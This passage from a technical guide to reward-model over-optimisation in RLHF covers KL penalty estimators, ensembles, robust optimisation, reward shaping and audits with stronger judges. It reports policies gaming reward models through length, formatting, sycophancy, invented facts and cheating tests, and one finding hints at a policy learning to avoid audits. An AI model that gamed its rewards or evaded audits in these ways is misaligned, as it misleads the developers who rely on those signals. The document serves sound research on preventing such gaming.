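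Average scores can also hide over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. At high KL divergence the two distributions moved apart again in every round, even in later rounds where the average scores were close. The highest-scoring responses are especially important to check because they have the most influence on the next update. Reading a few dozen of them at each checkpoint is quick and needs no gold model.

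Growing length and heavier formatting are easy to track, and Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. But some tasks need longer answers. Comparing old and new answers of similar length shows whether the content has improved. Stable length doesn't rule out over-optimisation, because a policy can exploit features that don't change the word count. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, as a surface feature alongside length and formatting. Testing for sycophancy requires prompts in which the user is wrong.

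KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not whether the move was good. In the earlier example with only A–B pairs, two policies with almost the same divergence had gold rewards of 0.685 and 0.467. Divergence can increase because of harmless changes in wording, and it can hardly change when a small, well-aimed change alters behaviour. It works best for comparing runs that use the same method and reward model. If earlier runs declined near a certain divergence, a new one is likely to do the same. That value can't be carried over from best-of-n to PPO, or from one reward model to a much better one.

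Loss of diversity tends to appear late. In the example, entropy first rises from 0.94 under the reference policy to 1.05 at β = 1, because the three responses become more evenly likely as C's probability grows. It then drops to 0.83 at β = 0.5 and 0.26 at β = 0.25, by which time the gold reward is almost gone. A correct reward model would also reduce entropy, to 0.14 at β = 0.25, as the policy settled on B. Low diversity is therefore evidence of over-optimisation only if quality has also stalled. Diversity is still worth monitoring, because it is hard to restore with further training.

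Offline DPO produces no responses as it trains, so the developer can see these signs only by sampling from the policy at intervals. Given how early the decline began in Rafailov and colleagues' runs, the developer should take the first samples well before training has used a quarter of the data. With any method, frequent checkpoints let the developer return to a policy from before the stall, which Wolf and colleagues' results suggest is safer than trying to repair a damaged policy with more training.

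## Setting the penalty for leaving the reference policy

A strong penalty keeps a policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably, but it also limits real improvement. In the three-response example, the gold reward peaks at β = 1.24, but a developer can't calculate that value without access to the gold reward. The same β has different effects in different algorithms, and in online training its effect depends heavily on how the code estimates the divergence.

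### What β does in each algorithm

PPO, RLOO and GRPO measure the penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty on C grows as C becomes more common.

In DPO, β scales the log ratios of the responses in a fixed dataset. If 73 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, the loss is lowest when B's log ratio exceeds A's by 1/β. At β = 1, that makes B 2.7 times as likely relative to A as it was under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When a pair has only one label, β controls how soon its effect on training fades. Its weight falls to about 0.05 once the log ratios differ by 3/β, which is 3 at β = 1 and 30 at β = 0.1.

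None of this measures how far the policy has moved. In the earlier case with only A–B pairs, one of the policies that minimised the loss answered C 90 per cent of the time. Its log ratios for A and B are −2.76 and −1.76, so their average in a training log would be negative, although the KL divergence is 1.77. A developer who uses DPO can find the divergence only by sampling from the policy.

### Three estimates of the divergence

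Online training can only estimate the divergence from samples. The three usual estimates for a sampled response y are

- K1 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )
- K2 = ½ [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]²
- K3 = π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1 + log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Most code computes them for each token and adds the results. In the example, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives these values.

| Estimate | A | B | C | Average under the policy |
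|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.84 | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.258 |
| K2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.294 |
| K3 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.258 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence of 0.258, but K2 does not. K3 is never negative and varies less between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.23 compared with 0.72 for K1. This makes it a good choice for monitoring, but an accurate estimator does not necessarily make a good penalty.

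### Inside the reward or in the loss

PPO and RLOO usually subtract the KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss and differentiates it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that differentiating an estimate generally gives the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters both the log ratio of each response and the chance of sampling it, but differentiating the estimate captures only the change in the log ratio.

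With K1 in the loss, the penalty disappears. The reference policy is fixed, so the derivative of K1 is the derivative of log π(y). This pushes down the probability of every sampled response with the same strength, however far that probability has moved. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes average to zero, leaving only noise. In Tang and Munos's small experiments, a policy trained to minimise this loss drifted away from its target. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which tested the estimates on diffusion language models, reports that the KL estimate became negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, while the gradients kept growing.

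K2 is a biased estimate of the intended divergence, but its derivative, the log ratio times the derivative of log π(y), averages to the divergence's gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same result. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that K2's gradient becomes biased when the samples come from an outdated policy, though generally less than those of K1 and K3. It proposes a combined term with K3's value and K2's gradient.

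K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO choice, gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This still pulls the policy toward the reference policy, but it balances the reward at a different point,

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example at β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.225, 0.327 and 0.448, so C is the most common response and the expected gold reward is 0.327 instead of 0.467. The swapped penalty is not always the weaker one. At β = 0.25 it holds C to 0.84, compared with 0.93 under the intended penalty. The resting point given earlier for GRPO, where C had a probability of 0.456, assumed the intended gradient. With K3 in the loss, C reaches 0.550.

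Using K3 in the reward is worse. A has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, so a correct penalty should raise its probability, and K1 does this with a bonus of 0.84. K3 instead gives A a penalty of 0.48, slightly more than it gives C. This makes A even less likely, which increases the penalty. If A's probability fell to 0.01, its K3 penalty would be 45.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with RLOO, at values of β from 0.05 to 1.

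| Estimate and position | Average gradient on fresh samples | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended one | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable options, K1 in the reward did better on every test. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage with Qwen was 6 per cent on maths and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training domain. With Llama, it was 16 per cent on maths and 4 per cent on science, so the results don't show whether the benefit is larger on maths or science. The researchers did not test K2, and all the rewards came from checking answers rather than from a learned reward model.

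Another reason to put the penalty in the reward is that each token's update then takes account of the penalties on later tokens. In the two-token version of the example, B and C share an opening token, and the choice of that token affects how much divergence the second token can add. A loss computed separately for each token misses this effect, even with K2. Tang and Munos found that the correct gradient makes a significant difference when the divergence is large.

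### When the penalty fails

Even a correct KL penalty is small for extreme behaviour that is very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the penalty therefore fails to prevent such behaviour. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. The result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

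Suppose that the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. To construct it, choose a high threshold t, raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest. These responses contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL cost is about

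(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) ).

The table shows the cost for c = 10 with two tails. The probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the first and e^(−t) in the second.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward by 10 points by giving an extremely overrated answer once in 100,000 responses, which adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. If the gold reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference policy's level as the divergence approaches zero. The proxy reward then rises without limit while quality stays at the reference policy's level. A larger β doesn't solve this, because the policy can shrink the KL penalty again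 by giving even more overrated answers less often. The formula for the optimal policy is also undefined, because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

Light-tailed errors are different if they are also independent of quality. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

exp( (gold + error) / β ) = exp( gold / β ) × exp( error / β ).

When the gold reward and the reward model's error are independent, the factor exp(error/β) cancels out of the distribution of gold rewards. The policy then has the same expected gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, although its KL divergence from the reference policy is higher. This holds as long as the average of exp(error/β) is finite, which is true at every β for normally distributed errors and at no β for heavy-tailed ones.

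Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses. Selecting for very high proxy rewards then returns middling responses, because only a large error can produce such a reward. The three-response example also violates independence, since C has all the error.

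The researchers examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail the scores of real reward models have. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the Llama responses both looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in reward. Best-of-n sampling would reach the same divergence with about 1.7 million samples.

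These checks suggest that the theorem's worst case does not describe the two models, but they can't rule it out. Light-tailed scores usually, but not always, mean light-tailed errors. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and newer reward models may behave differently. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and the researchers think training would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They attribute the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality. This dependence is the more pressing problem for a developer, because limiting the range of the scores removes heavy tails but not dependence. Limiting the range can also be harmful if real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as in financial trading.

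### Chi-squared penalties

One alternative is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which charges much more for making a rare response common. Huang and colleagues proposed this for DPO in 2024, and Laidlaw and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in *Correlated Proxies*. A simple version of the objective is

expected reward − (β/2) × Σ ( π(y) − π_ref(y) )² / π_ref(y).

Unless β is so small that some response reaches zero probability, the optimum is

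π(y) = π_ref(y) × [ 1 + ( r(y) − r̄ ) / β ],

where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward. A response's probability therefore grows in proportion to its advantage in reward, rather than exponentially. In the example at β = 1, A, B and C receive 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24. The expected gold reward peaks at 0.667, when β = 0.6, while the best it reaches with a KL penalty is 0.472.

At this optimum, the rise in expected gold reward equals the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards under the reference policy, divided by β. In the example the covariance is 0.16, which matches the rise from 0.40 to 0.56 at β = 1. So if the two rewards are positively correlated on the reference policy's responses, a strong enough chi-squared penalty guarantees an improvement, even if errors depend on quality. Heavy tails are also less dangerous. With a tail of 1/t³, adding 10 points through responses above t =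 1,000 incurs a chi-squared penalty of about 50,000. The protection fails only when the tails are so heavy that the variance of the rewards is infinite.

The example makes the method look better than it is, because the overrated response is also rare. If C's score were accurate, the chi-squared penalty would make the best answer less likely. A weak penalty still leads to over-optimisation, and at β = 0.125 the gold reward drops to 0.16.

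Solving this optimum for the reward, as DPO does, gives an implicit reward of β π(y)/π_ref(y), without DPO's usual logarithm. Huang and colleagues add the ratio and its logarithm, which keeps every probability above zero. However, their loss does not determine the probability of a response that appears in no pair. If all pairs compare A with B, a third response C can still take nearly all the probability, because the logarithm dominates the ratio when the probabilities of A and B are small.

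### An added supervised loss

A supervised term deals with unseen responses more directly. Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024 adding an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred response:

DPO loss − α log π(y_w),

where α sets the weight of the new term. The three policies that tie under DPO when the pairs contain only A and B have imitation losses of 0.59 (no C), 0.97 (the optimal policy at β = 1) and 2.89 (mostly C). Any positive α therefore favours the policy that never answers C.

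The term would have the same effect if C were the best response, because it favours whatever the dataset contains. It also pulls the policy toward the quality of the preferred responses, which is a disadvantage when the policy already writes better ones. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, imitation moved the model toward its examples, while DPO moved it far past them. A supervised loss is therefore most suitable when the preferred responses are good enough to copy.

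### Early stopping and a moving reference

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. To see why, suppose each training step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η r(y)) and rescales. After k steps from the reference policy with no penalty, the policy equals the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/(kη), so stopping earlier is equivalent to using a larger β. Real updates only approximate this, because responses share parameters.

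Early stopping needs no reference policy, but it needs an independent judge to identify when to stop. With a penalty, training eventually settles, though this may take a long time. In the same simplified model, the policy takes about 1/(ηβ) steps to approach its resting point, and β has little effect before then. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that the initial response to a change in the reward did not depend on β.

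Another option is to move the reference policy during training. This slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. Some methods periodically replace the reference with the current policy, while *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of past policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k complete rounds at β, each starting from the previous round's policy, have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the example, two rounds at β = 1 would therefore raise C's probability to 0.61 and lower the gold reward to 0.33.

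In the paper's experiments, resets and a smaller β produced similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The formula can't explain this difference, so the researchers looked for the cause in how training proceeds. Resets may therefore be better than simply lowering β, but the developer should keep measuring divergence from the original model, because divergence from the latest reference will stay small.

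### Dropping the penalty

Some recipes for maths and code remove the KL term, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs. Shah and colleagues found that both stable versions of the penalty gave higher maths accuracy at lower β, which is consistent with the earlier argument that an exact check stays accurate as the policy drifts.

Besides guarding against an inaccurate reward, a penalty can stabilise training. Shah and colleagues also trained with samples from policies that were 5 to 20 updates out of date, as large training systems often do to save time. Training was unstable without a penalty, and adding one at β = 0.005 stabilised it, either as K1 in the reward or as K3 in the loss. Checks can also cover only part of the goal. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning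 and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

The argument for dropping the penalty does not apply to learned rewards, which lose accuracy as the policy drifts. A developer can leave the penalty out of a short run and stop the run early, but early stopping also limits how far the policy drifts. When a reward combines an exact check with a learned score, the learned part still needs a limit.

### Why published values of β are hard to compare

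Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so a value of β means little unless you also know the scale of the rewards.

| Run | Algorithm | β | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 0.05, rechecked at 0.0325 | Scores from 17 learned reward models |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | RLOO | 0.005 | Learned scores, divided by 2.161 |
| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | RLOO | 0.05 to 1 | Check of a maths answer |
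| Shah and colleagues, outdated samples | Dr. GRPO | 0.005 | Check of an answer |

The first value is ten times the second, but the penalties would be equally strong if the scores in the first run had a standard deviation of 10 before any scaling. In Wang and colleagues' RLOO study, the original reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.161, so their β of 0.005 is equivalent to 0.0108 on the original scale.

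GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which removes the reward's scale, so its values of β carry over better from one reward model to another. They still can't be copied to RLOO. In DPO, the preference labels fix the scale, because the implicit reward is measured in log odds.

At β = 0.005, a score advantage of one standard deviation would multiply a response's relative odds by e²⁰⁰ at the optimum, so in practice the length of the run limits how far the policy moves more than β does. Copying a published β without also copying the learning rate and number of steps can give very different results from those published.

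### A procedure for choosing β

1. Fix the scale of the rewards before tuning. Sample about 16 responses to each of several hundred prompts from the reference policy, and measure the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt. Record β together with this number.
2. Read the highest-scoring samples and check for extreme outliers. If a few scores are far above the rest for no good reason, clip them, since no value of β protects reliably against a heavy tail.
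3. Choose the form of the penalty. K1 in the reward has the best support. If the code requires a loss term, K2 gives the intended gradient for each token. Avoid K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward.
4. Estimate the upper end of the range without training. Weight the samples from step 1 by exp(reward/β), and calculate the average reward and KL divergence for several values of β. With 16 samples per prompt, this method can't represent a divergence above log 16, or about 2.8, so ignore any β at which one sample takes nearly all the weight.
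5. Train short pilots at that value and at several smaller ones, each about a third of the last. Keep the learning rate the same, and run them long enough for their KL divergences to separate. If they never do, the number of steps is limiting the policy, and the developer should tune that instead.
6. Plot an independent judge's win rate against the KL divergence from the original model, using the average of K3 on fresh samples. State whether the divergence is per token or per response, because 0.02 per token is 10 for a response of 500 tokens.
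7. Choose the β and checkpoint with the best win rate. If several are within sampling error, take the one with the smallest divergence. Repeat the pilots after any change to the reward model, its normalisation or the algorithm.

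## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Keeping the policy near its starting point limits the damage from C's inflated score but doesn't correct it. Other repairs change the scores or how strongly they affect the policy. These repairs address different errors, and one that works with one reward model can make training worse with another.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how strongly disagreement between the models lowers the result.

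Suppose three reward models score A at 0 and B at 1 but score C at 2, 2 and −1.

| Method | C's combined score | Probability of C at β = 1 | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that scores C at 2 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Taking the minimum of the models' scores removes C's lead over B, and taking the mean reduces it to a tie. If all three models scored C at 2, every method would return 2. An ensemble can therefore expose only the errors that its members don't share.

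Pessimism can also reduce the gold reward when the models disagree about a good response. If the third model scored B at −1 as well, taking the minimum would lower the expected gold reward to 0.22, below the reference policy's 0.4, while taking the mean would give 0.42.

The models also need a common zero point, because preference pairs don't determine the overall level of a model's scores on a prompt. Suppose the third model scores A, B and C at 5, 6 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and −1, which expresses the same preferences. Its scores are then never the lowest, so the minimum returns 0, 1 and 2. The variance penalty does worse, because the models now appear to disagree more about A and B than about C. With λ = 0.5, the combined scores are −1.11, −0.11 and 2.22. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before combining the scores removes the problem.

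The original experiments used five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. In the runs with noisy labels, a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels and 30 per cent with clean ones. Averaging the rewards still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two pessimistic methods did not. With PPO, the pessimistic methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but β = 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward.

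Later results are less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a variance penalty, with a total size about the same as that of a single model. The ensemble did worse than the single model in all four summarisation tests and better in both tests on general instructions. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) found that policies still exploit a feature when every member of the ensemble rewards it. Such agreement is likely when the members start from the same pretrained model, as they did in the original experiments.

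Combining reward models built on different base models does not guarantee an improvement. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen policy with RLOO on the minimum of two reward models from different families. AI judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's in 61.4 per cent of comparisons, against 66.6 per cent for a policy trained on a single reward model. But the gold reward models rated the ensemble's policy slightly higher, at 1.78 standard deviations above the baseline compared with 1.67. Its answers were also longer, averaging 728 tokens instead of 424. Two training runs are too few to show which evaluators were right.

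An ensemble of five needs five reward models during training and five scores for every response. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed reducing this computation by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. If the models differ only in their final linear layer, this gives exactly the mean score, so C would receive 1. If they differ in deeper layers, the result only approximates the mean. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, but it doesn't show when the original models' scores would have differed, and it keeps any error they share.

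### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation expresses doubt without training several reward models. It assumes that the true scores for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by a total of up to δ, and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. With no KL penalty, the standard version maximises

expected score − δ × (the largest probability of any response).

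This discourages the policy from concentrating on any response, including a good one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it is too cautious. Their method, DRRO, minimises the worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for whichever scores turn out to be true. For a single prompt, it maximises

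expected score − max over y of [ r(y) − δ π(y) ].

With δ = 2 in the example, the standard version gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, while DRRO gives B 0.25 and C 0.75. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO's policy is at least as good as the standard one if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Here it wrongly ranks C above B, so DRRO's gold reward is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the standard version. DRRO hedges against errors in the size of the scores but still relies heavily on their order.

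A language model has too many possible responses to calculate the maximum directly, so DRRO estimates it from a GRPO group. It then adds a bonus to each response's score. The bonus is larger when the score is high and the response is improbable. DRRO also raises δ as the policy moves away from its starting point. The method adds very little computation, because the trainer already has the probabilities and scores.

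In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The table gives the largest improvement in gold reward during training.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 |

These are peak values, and the gold reward could still fall if the policy drifted too far. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the method. A developer without one would have to collect human labels instead. A simpler version of DRRO, which gave the entire bonus to one response in each group, reached only 1.17, so the improvement over GRPO depends on how the bonus is distributed.

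### Limiting the effect of a score

Fu and colleagues (2025) studied bounded reward shaping, which passes the reward model's scores through a curve that flattens at both ends, without changing the reward model itself. One version subtracts a reference answer's score from each score, then applies the logistic function σ. If the reference answer scores 1, the scores 0, 1 and 2 become 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. At β = 0.25, C's probability is then 0.30, close to the 0.32 it has without shaping at β = 1. If the reward model's error grows and C's score rises from 2 to 5, its probability rises to 0.53 with shaping, compared with 0.90 without shaping at β = 1.

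Shaping takes almost no extra compute, and it removes the heavy tails that a KL penalty doesn't reliably protect against. But it doesn't change the order of the responses, so C still scores higher than B. Shaping can also conflict with GRPO. Three responses that score 8, 9 and 10 above the reference answer have almost identical shaped scores, so RLOO would hardly distinguish between them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and gives them advantages of −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, which restores most of the pressure towards higher scores that shaping had removed.

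Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, instead asks how easily a small change in the reward model would reverse an update. An error that turns a negative advantage positive moves the policy in the wrong direction. The method considers changes only to the reward model's final linear layer, which converts the hidden representation h into a score. The smallest change that would reverse the sign of a response's advantage A has size

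Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average representation. The advantage is then multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ, so its size shrinks by ε times the response's distance from the group average.

Suppose that, in a group of eight responses, C has an advantage of 1.25 but an unusual representation, 5 units from the average. B has an advantage of 0.25 and is 0.5 units from the average. Δ is 0.25 for C and 0.5 for B. With ε = 0.3, the advantages become −0.25 for C and 0.10 for B, so the policy moves away from C and toward B. In practice, ε is set for each batch so that a fixed share of the updates reverse direction.

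Ono and colleagues added this step to Dr. GRPO. The table shows how often a gold model ranked the policy's answers above the reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
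| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The gain was largest when the reward model was small, and it shrank as the researchers added preference data. With the smallest policy, stopping Dr. GRPO early would not have matched SignCert-PO, because the highest gold reward during the Dr. GRPO run was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward. The extra step took almost no time. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, and both methods collapsed at β = 0.001. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which a developer can't do without a trusted judge.

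SignCert-PO does not detect confident reward-model errors on ordinary-looking responses. A large error can also distort the advantages of the other responses in its group by changing the average score. In the group A, A, B, C, an error that raises C's score from 2 to 5 changes B's advantage from 0.25 to −0.5, so the policy learns to avoid B, the best response. Reducing C's weight afterwards does not correct B's advantage.

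### Length, formatting and other known biases

The quickest remedy for a reward model that overrates long answers is to subtract a penalty for length, but this can't separate useful detail from padding. Suppose a reward model gives answers A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2. A has 100 tokens, B has 200 because it needs them, and C has 400 because of padding. Subtracting λ for each doubling in length from A changes the scores to 0, 1 − λ and 2 − 2λ. B outscores C only if λ is greater than 1, but then A outscores B.

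Wang and colleagues tried a length penalty in their study of rent-seeking. In 150-step pilots, they found a value that kept answers close to their original length. In the full 600-step runs, the average answer length fell from 224 tokens to 152, and the policy's win rate was 60.4 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent without a penalty.

A developer can instead correct the preference data by adding pairs of similar length, or pairs with the same content and different formatting. Rewarding length or formatting does not reduce the loss on these pairs. The developer can also give the reward model two output heads. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) trains one head to follow length and the other to be independent of it, then discards the length head before policy training. These methods change what the reward model learns, so we can infer little about them from the poor results with a length penalty. They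 do require the developer to know which features to correct.

Wang and colleagues show how to find behaviours that raise the proxy reward more than the gold reward supports. They looked for pairs of responses with nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards, and had an AI judge describe the differences. They then removed one behaviour at a time from the trained policies' answers and scored the answers again to measure how much each behaviour contributed to "rent", the part of the proxy reward that the gold reward did not support.

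Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the extra rent when a Qwen policy was trained on a Qwen reward model, but at most 4 per cent with a Llama reward model. Length accounted for 14 to 30 per cent. Closing summaries usually reduced the extra rent, because the gold models gave them more reward than the proxy did, so removing them would have been a mistake.

Length, formatting and the other rewritten behaviours together explained at most half of the rent. Much of the remainder was harder to detect in the text. Neither reward model could check facts, but they rewarded different ways of sounding helpful. Policies trained on the Qwen reward model invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of answers about things that did not exist. Policies trained on the Llama reward model invented far fewer, but they left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, often explaining how to look up the answer instead.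 Correcting for length and formatting would not have fixed either problem.

### Refreshing the reward model

Wolf and colleagues repeatedly labelled some of the policy's current responses and retrained the reward model. Each round helped, but less than the one before. The cost is mainly in the labels, and two methods are designed to avoid it.

In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues proposed reweighting the existing preference pairs to match the current policy's outputs. A pair's weight is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the policy in the example has moved to the optimum at β = 1, each B–C pair counts as 3.7 pairs and each A–B pair as half a pair. The reward model then learns more from the B–C comparison, which it gets wrong. The method requires correct B–C labels in the old data, and the weights become very uneven once the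 policy has moved far from the one that produced the pairs.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) introduced SAVE, a method in which the reward model learns from its own scores. The reward model also learns to predict the policy's average score on each prompt. Responses that score well above this prediction become positive examples, and those that score well below it become negative ones. SAVE leaves out responses near the average at first and includes more of them as training proceeds. After updating the reward model, it rescores the same responses and trains the policy on the new scores.

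SAVE raised the initial reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent, and the improvement was consistent across GRPO, RLOO and a related algorithm, GSPO. The improved reward model also produced better policies, raising length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores from 51.7 to 54.2 per cent.

SAVE's weakness is that it adds no outside information about which answers are better. In the group A, A, B, C, the average score is 0.75. C is far above it and B only slightly, so an early update could keep C as a positive example and ignore B, which would strengthen the error. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can develop shared blind spots. SAVE is therefore better suited to refining a mostly accurate reward model than to correcting a confident mistake.

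### Auditing with a stronger judge

If a better judge exists but costs too much to score every response, it can check a sample during training. Wang and colleagues tested such audits in their rent-seeking study. The proxy reward model did not change. An audited response received its gold reward in place of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance:

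gold − F × max( 0, proxy − gold − tolerance ).

The experiments varied the audit probability p and the fine F but kept p × F at 1. In the three-response example with a tolerance of 1, an audit always lowers C's reward by F, because C's proxy reward is 2 too high. B's reward stays at 1. The last column gives the real policy's win rate against its starting point.

| Audit probability | F | C's reward if audited | C's average reward | Win rate in the experiment |
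|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | – | 2.00 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | −50 | 0.96 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | −20 | 0.90 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | −5 | 0.60 | 71.4% |

All three audit policies make C less rewarding than B on average, but frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to noise. With RLOO, a single fine could dominate an update, and the lowest advantage was −28.7 at a 2 per cent audit rate, compared with −7.5 at 20 per cent. GRPO would limit this effect, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65 in absolute value.

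Frequent audits also supply more gold rewards. Auditing 5 per cent of responses without fines gave a win rate of 68.0 per cent, so most of the gain at that audit rate came from the fines. No run tested 20 per cent audits without fines. Using the gold reward for every response gave a win rate of 75.7 per cent, but needed about 307,000 gold scores, compared with 15,000 for 5 per cent audits and 61,000 for 20 per cent audits.

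The researchers also tried auditing a response whenever two proxy reward models disagreed about it by more than a threshold. This method reached 73.1 per cent, but its gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. The share of responses audited rose from a planned 5 per cent to 8.2 per cent as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was not statistically significant.

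The size of the correction matters with automatic checks too. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies GRPO with a test that takes little compute but that a policy can pass without solving the task. Suppose two of four answers pass by cheating and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If an audit lowers the cheating answers' rewards to 0, all four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Lowering them to −1 reverses the original advantages, so the policy learns to avoid cheating. In coding experiments, starting with the groups that had few passing answers suppressed cheating with half as many audits.

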